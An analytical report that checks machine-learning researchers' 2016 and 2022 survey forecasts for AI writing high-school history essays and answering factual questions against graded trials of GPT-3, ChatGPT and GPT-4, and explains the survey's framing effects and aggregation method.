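# Researchers' forecasts for AI essay writing and factual question answering, compared with what language models did

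## What exactly were researchers asked to predict?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of questionnaires in which machine-learning researchers estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future effects of AI, ran it in 2016 with academics from Yale and Oxford, and again in 2022 and 2023. Its best-known results are forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The questionnaires also cover 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. This report covers four of them: writing a history essay for a high-school class and answering three kinds of factual question.

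People now use language models for all four tasks every day, so the forecasts can be checked. How accurate they look depends a great deal on exactly how each task was defined.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. A large language model has billions of parameters. When a user requests an essay, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the essay is finished. Chatbot developers usually train the model further on example conversations and human ratings, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing it. Because training leaves a lot of factual knowledge in the parameters, a model can answer questions without looking anything up, which researchers call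 closed-book answering. In search-assisted answering, the model searches the web first.

Three releases by the company OpenAI matter most for the timeline. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and opened the model to selected developers that June. It released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. All three came after the 2016 survey. When researchers answered the 2022 survey, GPT-3 was two years old and the release of ChatGPT was four months away.

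### The people who answered

For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The 352 researchers (21%) who replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016 are the 2016 panel.

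About one in five researchers responded, so people with strong views about AI may have been overrepresented. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of researchers who had not replied. They judged the differences small, which is a little generous, since respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for the others. But neither seniority nor citation count predicted when respondents expected machines to outdo humans at everything, so these differences probably had little effect on the forecasts for history essays.

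The second survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), drew on authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The organisers randomly split these authors with another team running its own survey, then emailed roughly 4,271 people whose addresses they could find. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, they received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. This report calls the respondents the 2022 panel.

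The two panels answered nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 32 tasks stayed the same from 2016 through 2023, apart from minor edits to keep the descriptions accurate.

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each respondent received four of the 32 tasks at random, so the forecast for any one task comes from about 40 people rather than all 352. The organisers also split respondents between two ways of asking the question. Some estimated how many years would pass before a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing), while others estimated how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Each framing of a task was therefore answered by perhaps 20 researchers. Respondents in 2022 also received only a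 random part of the questionnaire.

### The four tasks

The wording below follows AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, an export of the original questionnaire. The last column shows how many people in the 2016 panel forecast each task.

| Task | What the system must do | Sample questions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | Write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" | 42 |
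| Factoid question | Answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than a relevant expert who has internet access, having found the answer on the internet | The name of the poison in oleander, a garden shrub; the number of lizard species in Great Britain | 46 |
| Open-ended question | The same, for factual questions that need an explanation | Why lights dim when a microwave starts; when home insurance pays for a new roof | 38 |
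| Unsettled question | Give good answers to factual questions with no definite correct answer | "What causes the demographic transition?"; whether the thylacine is extinct; how safe a visit to a chiropractor is | 47 |

(The demographic transition is the historical fall from high birth and death rates to low ones. The thylacine is the Tasmanian tiger, whose last known member died in a zoo in 1936.)

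### What would count as a high-grade essay?

The essay task has two conditions, and neither comes with a measuring stick.

The organisers set no numerical threshold for "high grades" and named no grading scale, country, essay length or kind of teacher. They also didn't say how often the system has to succeed. On a lenient reading, one A from one teacher is enough. On a strict reading, the system has to earn top marks on whatever question the teacher sets, without a person picking the best of ten attempts. Something near the strict reading seems fairer, since few people would call a student a high achiever because of one good essay. Even the strict standard is a high-school one, which many teenagers meet.

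This vagueness has already led to disagreement. Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 and judged that the essay milestone had not yet been met. In the comments under Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, he and his readers cited press reports and a teacher's verdict on ChatGPT's work. Much of their disagreement was about what grade, on what kind of essay, would count as meeting the milestone.

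"Pass plagiarism detectors" had a fairly plain meaning in 2016. Schools used text-matching checkers, which look for passages that an essay shares with existing documents, so the condition rules out a system that pastes together paragraphs from an encyclopedia. After ChatGPT appeared, schools also began to use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. These can flag an essay that shares no sentence with any document. The 2016 panel is very unlikely to have had such software in mind, so text-matching is the natural reading. Someone reading the phrase today could easily think it refers to AI-text detectors. The 2022 panel answered a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so it is less clear how they understood it.

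None of the four tasks requires that a teacher be unable to tell the essay from a student's, though readers may assume the essay task does. The organisers did set such conditions elsewhere in the same list, where AI Impacts records that they asked about a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor, and about a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by Taylor Swift. For the essay they asked only about grades and plagiarism, so an essay that a teacher recognises as machine-written can still meet the grade condition if the teacher would give it an A.

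The abstract by Grace and colleagues could also mislead readers about the essay question. It lists high-school essays among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", but the question put to the panel did not mention outperforming humans.

### What does it mean to beat an expert with a search engine?

Factoid and open-ended questions do involve a human opponent, and a strong one.

Read literally, "any" means that the system fails if the expert does better on even one easily searched question. Nobody could verify that a system meets this standard, and no human expert would meet it either. A workable version is that the system does better across a large and varied sample of questions. Even this is awkward to test, because a fair comparison needs a different expert "on the relevant topic" for each subject: a toxicologist for the oleander, a herpetologist for the lizards, an electrician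 for the microwave.

Then there is "better". By construction, a web search already turns up the answer to these questions, and the expert is allowed to search. So on most factoid questions the expert will be right. If the system is right too, that's a draw, and a draw is not a win. The system can pull ahead on accuracy only where experts slip, or where the question is less simple than it looks. (The lizard question is one of these. Britain has three native species if the legless slow worm counts, and more if introduced wall lizards do.)

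The wording doesn't make clear whether speed counts. If it does, a machine that replies in two seconds beats any expert with a browser. But the organisers defined their most general milestone as doing tasks "better and more cheaply" than human workers and wrote only "better" here, which suggests they meant the quality of the answer.

Open-ended questions leave more room for one answer to be really better than another. Dimming lights, for example, may be a harmless dip in voltage or a sign of bad wiring, and an answer can be better by covering both, by explaining how to tell them apart, or by being clearer. But somebody has to judge which answer is better. The organisers didn't specify whether that should be another expert or the person who asked, and the two may well prefer different answers.

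The last condition, "having found the answers on the internet", concerns method. In 2016 the obvious way to build such a system was to have it search for web pages and extract the answer, and the wording fits that approach. A language model that answers closed-book, without looking anything up, does not literally meet the condition, even if every answer is correct and it learned most of its facts from web text. Only a search-assisted system can satisfy the forecast as written, but the method doesn't matter to someone who just wants to know when AI could answer questions this well.

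For unsettled questions, the system only has to give "good answers". The task description doesn't mention an expert to beat, "any" question, or the internet. A good answer about chiropractors would presumably report what is known about the risks and be honest about what isn't, but this is a guess at what the organisers wanted. Oddly, respondents didn't predict an earlier date for this looser standard. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the 2016 panel's median answer was ten years, the same as for open-ended questions. Perhaps respondents paid more attention to how hard the questions sounded than to how good the answers had to be.

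### "Feasible" does not mean "done"

Respondents forecast when each task would be feasible, not when somebody would demonstrate a machine doing it. The organisers counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. They told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

A task therefore becomes feasible before its demonstration date, when someone publicly shows a system doing it. Suppose a lab unveils a system on 30 November after eight months of work. The task was feasible by the end of March at the latest, because a lab starting then could do it in under a year. It may have been feasible well before that, if the lab could have started sooner.

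A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Levermore makes this point about his own scoring, and adds that labs may have reached some milestones without disclosing them, so his count of completed tasks is probably too low.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that avoided this difficulty. It asked researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences when milestones would be "achieved and made public", because an outsider can check that more easily. Respondents therefore had to guess what labs would want to do as well as what they could do. If the 2019 date for a task is earlier than the 2016 date, researchers' expectations moved, since they gave an earlier date for something harder, but a later date might be due entirely to the change of wording.

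The 2019 survey is of limited help for the four tasks here. Zhang and colleagues replaced the high-school essay with a ten-page essay for a college history class, with the sample question "How did the industrial revolution impact farming in the United Kingdom?" Their published list of milestones doesn't include the three question-answering tasks. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the surveys before and after it. This is clearly true of the essay, because the school level, the length and the criterion for when AI has achieved the task all changed.

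In the supplement to their paper, Zhang and colleagues, the 2019 team, noted the progress of language models since 2016 and wrote that milestones such as the high-school history essay and the factoid questions might already be feasible. As far as they knew, nobody had tested recent models on these tasks. Their paper is dated 10 June 2022, two days before the 2022 survey opened.

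## What dates did the 2016 and 2022 panels give?

The 2016 panel's forecast for the history essay has three dates: 2023, 2026 and 2036. Each is a year by which the panel gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible. The dates differ because the organisers asked some of the 42 respondents for years and the others for probabilities. The first group's answers gave 2023, the second group's gave 2036, and the two combined gave 2026.

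The table gives the numbers for all four tasks. The raw medians for 2016 come from AI Impacts, and the aggregate forecasts come from Grace and colleagues. The 2022 dates are medians that the writer Scott Alexander listed alongside the 2016 ones in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | People, 2016 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years (2016) | Aggregate forecast, 2016 | Median date, 2022 |
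|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 42 | 2, 7, 15 | 25%, 50%, 90% | 9.6 years (2026) | 2025 |
| Factoid question | 46 | 3, 5, 10 | 50%, 82.5%, 99% | 7.2 years (2023) | 2026.5 |
| Open-ended question | 38 | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 65%, 90% | 9.8 years (2026) | 2027 |
| Unsettled question | 47 | 4, 10, 17.5 | 40%, 70%, 90% | 10 years (2026) | 2032 |

### Two ways of asking

For the essay, the median answer for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities framing was seven years, which gives the date 2023. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability reached 50% only at the 20-year mark, in 2036.

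The two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Somebody who gives the essay an even chance by 2023 should give it a better than even chance by 2026. The two groups were randomly chosen halves of one panel, but a smooth curve through the fixed-probabilities medians reaches about 70% after ten years, while the median in the fixed-years group was 25%.

With about 20 people in each half, chance may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the same effect has appeared repeatedly. Grace and colleagues observed framing effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies, and AI Impacts saw the same pattern when it tested questions on workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away.

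The effect varies a lot by task, and the essay has one of the largest gaps on the list. The two dates are 2021 and 2026 for factoid questions, and 2026 and about 2029 for unsettled questions. The 2029 date assumes that the fixed-years answers rise in a straight line from 40% at ten years to 70% at twenty.

Open-ended questions are unusual in that both framings give the same even-odds date, 2026. But the fixed-years group, who answered in probabilities, were much less sure that the task would follow soon after that date. Their median is only 65% in 2036, whereas the fixed-probabilities median reaches 90% in 2031.

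Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature about which framing is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Alexander suspects that most respondents had no worked-out view and produced one on the spot, which would make their answers sensitive to small changes in wording. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". His explanation seems plausible for the essay question, since most machine-learning researchers in 2016 had probably never thought about when a program would earn an A in history. Asking about a date 50 years away may also make a long wait seem normal, though this is a guess.

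Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper gives the three dates in the fixed-years framing as 10, 25 and 50 years away, but the question wording that AI Impacts published has 10, 20 and 50. If the paper were right, the latest essay date would be 2041. The question wording is better evidence, and the second survey's questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) also has 20 years as the middle date for human-level AI.

### From three answers to one date

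Grace and colleagues had to put both kinds of answer into the same form to combine the groups. This is easy because either framing gives three points for each respondent on a graph of probability against year. They then took three steps.

1. **Fit a curve to each person's points.** They used the cumulative gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine it. The shape, k, controls how the curve bends, and the scale, θ, stretches it over a longer or shorter time. For each person they chose the k and θ that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. This is the method of least squares.
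2. **Average the curves.** For each future year they took the mean of everybody's probabilities. The result is the aggregate forecast, which statisticians call a mixture.
3. **Read off the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.**

The organisers kept this method for the later surveys, according to the definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

Grace and colleagues use "median" for the result of the third step, which is the midpoint of the averaged curve. Alexander also writes about medians, but his 2016 dates are the middle answers from one framing. As a result, both 2023 and 2026 have been published as the panel's median date for the essay.

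The essay medians are enough for a rough version of the calculation. For a gamma curve with shape 2, the probability that the task is feasible within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

where e is about 2.718. Take a scale of 4.1. At seven years, t/θ is 1.71, so P is 1 − 2.71 × 0.181, or 51%. At two years the formula gives 9%, and at 15 years it gives 88%. The fixed-probabilities medians were 10%, 50% and 90% at those points, so the fit is decent.

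The fixed-years medians need a flatter, slower curve. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 give 25%, 51% and 89% at 10, 20 and 50 years, against medians of 25%, 50% and 90%. (The formula for this shape is messier, but any spreadsheet has a gamma function.) Averaging the two curves gives:

| Years after 2016 | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 10% | 22% |
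| 10 | 70% | 25% | 47% |
| 10.6 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 15 | 88% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 96% | 51% | 73% |

The average crosses 50% at about 10.6 years, compared with the published figure of 9.6. The two differ because this calculation averages two curves, one from each group's median answers, while the published aggregate averages the individual curves of about 42 people. For factoid questions, the same method gives about 6.4 years (with shape 5 and scale 1.07 for one group, and shape 2 and scale 6 for the other), and the published figure is 7.2. The method can be off by about a year in either direction, but it shows where the middle date comes from.

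The combined forecast for the essay is 10.6 years, not 13.5, the midpoint of 7 and 20, because Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than years. The fixed-probabilities group expected the essay sooner and was also more confident, so its curve climbs steeply and has added a lot of probability by year ten, when the other group's curve is still low and rising slowly. When a panel splits this way, the confident early group affects the 50% date more.

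I would therefore be

 wary of reading 2026 as the view of a typical respondent. It is a compromise between two groups, and in neither group did the median for the essay reach 50% in that year.

### What if the organisers had averaged differently?

Grace and colleagues could have made several choices in the method differently. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the calculation with other choices. He used the 2023 answers about human-level AI and the automation of occupations, so his dates don't apply to essays or factoid questions, but his findings about the method do.

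He began with the gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers and so can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. For many respondents, the curve therefore misrepresents at least one of their answers. Least squares makes the bad cases worse, because it tends to match two points and miss the third badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

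Adamczewski tried replacing least squares with log loss, a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points. Both fitted individual forecasts better, but neither changed the aggregate much, and he suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable. So the choice of a gamma curve is probably not why the essay forecast was 2026.

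The choice of average matters far more. For each year, an analyst can use the mean probability or the median, which is the middle person's probability. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, which makes the forecast look more certain. The curves differ because opinion is lopsided. If most people give an event almost no chance by 2040 and a few think it nearly certain, those few raise the mean but not the median. Adamczewski preferred the median, but said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

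Averaging years instead of probabilities would give 13.5 years, or about 2029, for the essay medians. This method works badly on respondents' actual answers because a few enormous ones can dominate the mean. For the automation of all occupations, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing put the 50% point 70 years away, while the mean answer was 784,000 years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years.

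None of these corrections removes the framing effect. Adamczewski still pooled the two framings because he thinks a useful summary needs it. He concedes that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", and their objection has some merit for the essay question.

He also recommends against publishing a single year, and suggests giving the dates when the curve reaches 20% and 80%. On the rough essay curve above, those are about 2021 and 2041. That range is a much less impressive forecast than "2026", but it more accurately describes what the panel believed.

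### How precise are forecasts from 40 people?

Even with the same method, a different set of respondents would have produced different dates. The bars in Grace and colleagues' timeline of milestones run from the 25% point to the 75% point of the averaged curve, so they represent the respondents' own uncertainty about the future and would stay wide even if thousands of people had answered. They don't show how much the dates would have changed with different respondents.

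With 20 respondents, a 95% confidence interval for a raw median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the fifteenth-lowest, which is roughly the middle half of the group. That range is wide on these surveys because respondents disagree a great deal. Adamczewski reports that when the 2023 respondents estimated the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 90%. If only 20 people had answered that question, the median could plausibly have been almost anywhere in that range.

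The aggregate forecast uses both groups, which makes it a little more precise. Suppose individual probabilities for the essay around 2026 had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a reasonable guess given how far apart the two framings are. The average of 42 such answers has a standard error of 35/√42, or 5.4 points, and a 95% interval of about 11 points either way. The rough essay curve climbs by nearly four points a year near its midpoint, so 11 points amount to almost three years. On this estimate, another 42 researchers from the same conferences could have given an aggregate date from about 2023 to 2028.

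The aggregate forecasts of 9.6, 9.8 and 10 years are therefore indistinguishable. Factoid questions have an earlier forecast, 7.2 years, and also the earliest 50% date in the fixed-probabilities framing, so the panel probably did think they were easier, though this ranking is uncertain.

Data cleaning has a smaller effect on the dates. Some respondents in 2022 gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible because the probabilities are cumulative. Others seem to have divided 100% among the three dates. AI Impacts discarded answers that suggested these misunderstandings. Later changes to the code and the cleaning moved the 2022 aggregate date for human-level AI from 2059 to 2060. A one-year change matters little for a forecast nearly four decades out, but it would matter more for a task that the panel expected within five years.

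### The 2022 dates

The 2022 panel has fewer published numbers. AI Impacts' account of the survey has no results for individual tasks. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2022 aggregate dates on a chart beside those for 2023, but did not list them in a table. AI Impacts released the anonymised answers, so an analyst could calculate both kinds of median. Until somebody publishes that calculation for these tasks, Alexander's dates are the most usable figures, though they rest only on his reading of the data.

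Alexander doesn't say which framing his dates come from, but his 2016 dates for the four tasks (2023, 2021, 2026 and 2026) exactly match the fixed-probabilities medians. His 2022 dates are very likely fixed-probabilities medians too. They are three years from 2022 for the essay, four and a half for factoid questions, five for open-ended questions and ten for unsettled questions.

It is important to compare them with the right 2016 dates:

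| Task | 2016 raw median (fixed-probabilities) | 2022 median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years later |
| Factoid question | 2021 | 2026.5 | 5.5 years later |
| Open-ended question | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year later |
| Unsettled question | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years later |

Compared on the same basis, researchers' forecast for the essay moved two years later between the 2016 and 2022 panels. A reader who compares 2026, from the abstract of the 2017 paper, with 2025, from Alexander's article, will conclude that it moved one year earlier. A reader who started from the fixed-years date of 2036 would think it had moved eleven years earlier.

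Almost all the 2022 respondents were new, so these changes don't show individual researchers changing their minds. By Alexander's count, only 45 of about 740 had also answered in 2016.

Grace and colleagues' comparison of the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives some idea of how precise the 2022 answers are. They compared trimmed means (averages that leave out the most extreme answers) for the number of years until a 50% chance. For the essay, the mean was 1.2 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% interval from 2.7 years shorter to 0.2 years longer. For factoid questions it was 1.6 years shorter, and the interval again includes no change. The drops for open-ended questions (2.3 years) and unsettled questions (5 years) were clearer, but the interval for unsettled questions runs from 1.1 to 8.9 years.

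The 2016 groups were probably smaller than those of 2022, so comparisons between the two years should be at least as noisy. A shift of one or two years, as for open-ended questions and the essay, could easily be due to chance. The shifts of 5.5 and 6 years are less likely to be chance, but their exact size is unreliable because each 2016 median comes from about 20 people.

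## When could a language model write a history essay that earned high grades?

The dates by which the panels gave a model a 50% chance of writing a history essay that earned high grades range from 2023 to 2036. Checking these forecasts requires knowing when a model could first do this, and the best evidence is the marks teachers gave to model-written essays. Teachers and lecturers marked work by GPT-3 in 2021, by ChatGPT from December 2022 and by GPT-4 from early 2023. Most of these trials were small, and few of the essays were about history.

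### What does a high grade take?

The survey did not define "high grades", so any marking scheme is a stand-in. A good one comes from Advanced Placement (AP), a set of college-level courses and exams for American high school students. The College Board, which runs the exams, publishes its marking rules with real student answers and their marks. Under the rules in College Board's *AP World History* (2025), a long essay can earn up to six points. The table applies those rules to the survey's sample question about whaling and the industrial revolution, using illustrative examples that do not come from the College Board.

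| What markers look for | Points | How a whaling essay could earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 1 | A claim with a reason: whale oil kept mills lit and machines running, but coal mattered far more |
| Context | 1 | Wider background, such as the spread of cotton mills and their need for artificial light |
| Evidence | 2 | One point for two specific examples, such as sperm-whale oil as a lubricant and the whaling fortunes behind cotton mills in New Bedford, Massachusetts; another for using them to support the argument |
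| Analysis and reasoning | 2 | One point for organising the essay around cause and effect; another for a complex understanding, such as showing that industry first raised demand for whale oil and later replaced it with coal gas and kerosene |

Markers award nearly every point independently of the others. A thesis such as "Whaling affected the industrial revolution in many ways" would earn no point, because it only restates the question. The standard is not high, though. In the College Board's examples, a sentence that attributes the benefits of medical discoveries to "the existence of vaccines" barely passes.

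The last point is the hardest, and a passing phrase isn't enough to earn it. A student can get it by explaining several causes or effects, or by using at least four specific pieces of evidence to support a nuanced argument.

Markers also treat the essays as first drafts and forgive errors that don't damage the argument. One student earned six out of six for an essay on medical discoveries that credits the polio vaccine to "James Polk" in the 1960s. Jonas Salk developed it in the 1950s. So a language model could still earn full marks if it made an occasional false statement, as language models are known to do.

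Most students do much worse than that. College Board's *AP World History* (2025) also reports a mean of 2.97 points for the long essay on the same exam, with a standard deviation of 1.87. Five points is therefore a little over one standard deviation above average, and five or six seems a fair reading of "high grades". The standard has also been fairly stable. Truman Library's *AP History DBQ LEQ SEQ Rubrics*, a guide from the 2017–18 version of the exam, has the same four headings and six points.

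An AP essay differs somewhat from the essay the survey described. Students write it under a time limit and without references, whereas a history teacher may want a longer homework essay with a bibliography. A model that made up its sources could therefore do well on the exam but badly on the homework.

### GPT-3 and the B-minus

In early 2021, the education website EduRef hired a panel of professors to set essay prompts on US history, research methods, creative writing and law. According to TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021), EduRef gave the prompts to GPT-3 and to a group of undergraduates and recent graduates, and the professors marked the anonymised papers. GPT-3's history essay was about American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is fundamentally unlike other countries. It earned a B-minus, while two human writers earned a B and a C-plus.

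That is one history essay, and people helped produce it. Sam Larson, who managed the project, had GPT-3 generate two versions and picked the more essay-like one. He found the choice easy because one of the two usually just restated the prompt or made it longer, which is a reasonable continuation for a model without chatbot training. The team also edited the text lightly for length and repetition, but did not change its facts or grammar.

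If about half of the attempts are unusable, the model fails any strict reading of the condition. The case for a lenient reading is slightly stronger than it looks, because the graders were college professors and a high-school teacher might have been kinder. But a B-minus isn't a high grade, and there is no evidence here that a high-school teacher would have given a better one.

GPT-3 did worse where it had less text to draw on. It got a C for a research-methods paper on COVID-19 vaccines and failed creative writing. Larson had to start the creative writing piece for it with "Once upon a time". He thought history and law suited GPT-3 because so much factual text on both is readily available.

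### ChatGPT's first winter

ChatGPT's marks in the months after its release ranged from a first-class degree mark to an F.

Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022), in *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, used ChatGPT and a closely related OpenAI model, davinci-003, to answer the essay questions from a physics module at Durham University in England. Each submission consisted of five 300-word essays. Five markers independently graded ten submissions, and the average mark was 71%. British universities award a First, their highest class of degree, for marks of about 70% and above.

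ChatGPT's 71% was a First, but it was also the module average, so the work was typical of the course. The essays were also short, and a model can fill 300 words with sound general points and little detail. Still, ten submissions with an uncertainty of only two percentage points are much better evidence of consistency than one essay would be.

Humanities lecturers who tried their own assignments were less impressed. The lecturer who writes the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom (2023) gave ChatGPT an assignment like the ones he set his classes in December 2022, and judged the result worth a B or B-minus. He was disturbed that the model could easily produce a passable paper, but reassured that it could not easily produce a good one. The history professor Jacqueline Antonovich entered a midterm essay prompt and wrote that the answer "would earn an F", in a tweet quoted in an article that the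 newsletter Finimize linked to.

Both lecturers knew that a machine had written the essay, and neither was running an experiment. Knowing this could have lowered a mark if the professor wanted to reassure colleagues about cheating, or raised it if the professor was amazed that a program could write at all. Antonovich's F mainly shows that a history specialist could find the work very poor when others found it passable.

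In February 2023 the German technology site Basic Thinking (2023) reported how ChatGPT had done on papers from the Bavarian version of the Abitur, Germany's school-leaving exam. A history teacher gave it 9 points out of 15, the top of the "satisfactory" band. It did far better in history than in German, where the teacher thought it had grasped the author's basic intention but fallen well short in the execution. The history teacher also noticed that its answers varied in quality from one task to the next, which he said was often not the case with students.

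Nine out of 15 is only a decent pass, and it is probably the most relevant mark for the first version of ChatGPT because the subject and school level match the survey.

### What happened when 111 teachers rated the essays?

Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, ran a much larger trial. They took 90 topics, with one student essay on each, from an online forum where high-school students post English essays for feedback. The topics included whether schools should teach students to cooperate or to compete, and whether newspapers will disappear. They then asked ChatGPT for "an essay with about 200 words" on each topic, once with GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original chatbot) and once with GPT-4, and gave no further instructions.

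The 111 raters were secondary-school teachers in Germany. Each received up to six randomly chosen essays, without being told which ones humans had written. The teachers had signed up for a training session on ChatGPT and had just spent 45 minutes hearing about language models, so they presumably knew that some of the essays came from one. They scored each essay from zero to six on seven criteria and produced 658 ratings of 270 essays.

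| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

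GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat the students on every criterion by statistically significant margins. GPT-4 led the students by 1.2 standard deviations on logic and composition, which is very large for this kind of study. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was smaller and statistically significant only for logic, complexity and vocabulary.

Herbold and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such models "outperform humans in generating argumentative essays". The students were not native English speakers, and they had posted their essays to get help with them. The comparison therefore favors the models on language mastery, where the gap is widest. But language can't explain the whole result, since GPT-4 also scored a full point higher on logic.

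The bigger problem for the survey's question is that none of the topics are historical. They require no knowledge of dates, names or events, and Herbold and colleagues say that false facts hardly matter in essays of this type. A 200-word answer about newspapers doesn't test whether a model knows historical facts, such as what people did with whale oil.

The teachers also rated the essays rather than grading them. We can make a rough estimate of how many ratings were high by counting a five or six as high and assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve with the means and standard deviations that Herbold and colleagues report. About 56% of GPT-4's ratings would then be high, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5 and 26% for the students. These figures are approximate because the true ratings were not perfectly bell-shaped. By this estimate, GPT-4 wrote what a teacher would call a very good short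 essay a little more than half the time.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI announced GPT-4 with a list of exam scores, including a top score in AP US History. AP scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows GPT-4's results on the history and writing exams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), with its percentile range among human candidates. The last column gives the share of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 answered correctly.

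| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Multiple choice, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP US History | 4 (74th–89th) | 5 (89th–100th) | 87.3% |
| AP World History | 4 (65th–87th) | 4 (65th–87th) | 98.2% |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 51.1% |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 69.1% |
| GRE Writing (for graduate-school applicants) | 4 out of 6 (about 54th) | 4 out of 6 (about 54th) | none |

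Essays make up less than half of the score on an AP history exam, so the 5 in US History is not equivalent to an A for a history essay. NUM8ERS's study guide *AP World History* gives the weights as 40% for multiple choice, 20% for short answers, 25% for an essay based on supplied documents and 15% for the long essay.

The questions came from the 2022 exams. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-4 a high-scoring GRE essay as an example, to encourage sophisticated prose, and had it answer each question once. OpenAI hired one or two outside contractors with experience of grading such essays to mark each exam. It did not report whether the contractors knew that a model had written the essays.

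In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 scored a 5 in US History when it could read images and a 4 when it couldn't. OpenAI used the same written answers, including the essays, for both scores, so the extra point must have come from the multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4's AP World History result is more informative. It scored 98.2% on multiple choice, which was worth about 39 of the exam's 100 points. If it had also earned five-sixths of the 60 points for written answers, equivalent to five out of six on a long essay, its total would have been about 89. It got a 4 out of 5 on the exam, so either a 5 requires more than 89 points or its written answers earned less than five-sixths of the available points.

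The second explanation is far more likely. Miller (2025), in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*, reports that 13.9% of candidates got a 5 in 2025, when the average student earned only about half the essay points. A threshold near 90 would be very hard to reconcile with those results. The calculation is inexact because OpenAI approximated the official scoring with calculators from a public study site, but the margin is wide enough that even a fairly large error wouldn't change the conclusion.

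Herbold and colleagues also object that OpenAI was marking its own product, published total scores but not the essays or their individual marks, and did not report how closely the graders agreed. They think the example essay may have improved the results.

Results on other exams are consistent with the AP World History result. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* notes that GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 on the two AP English exams and GRE Writing, which all involve essays. The GRE result is fair evidence about essay writing because the score is entirely for writing. The AP English results are weaker evidence because GPT-4 also got about half of the multiple-choice questions wrong in English Language, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its essays contributed to the low scores.

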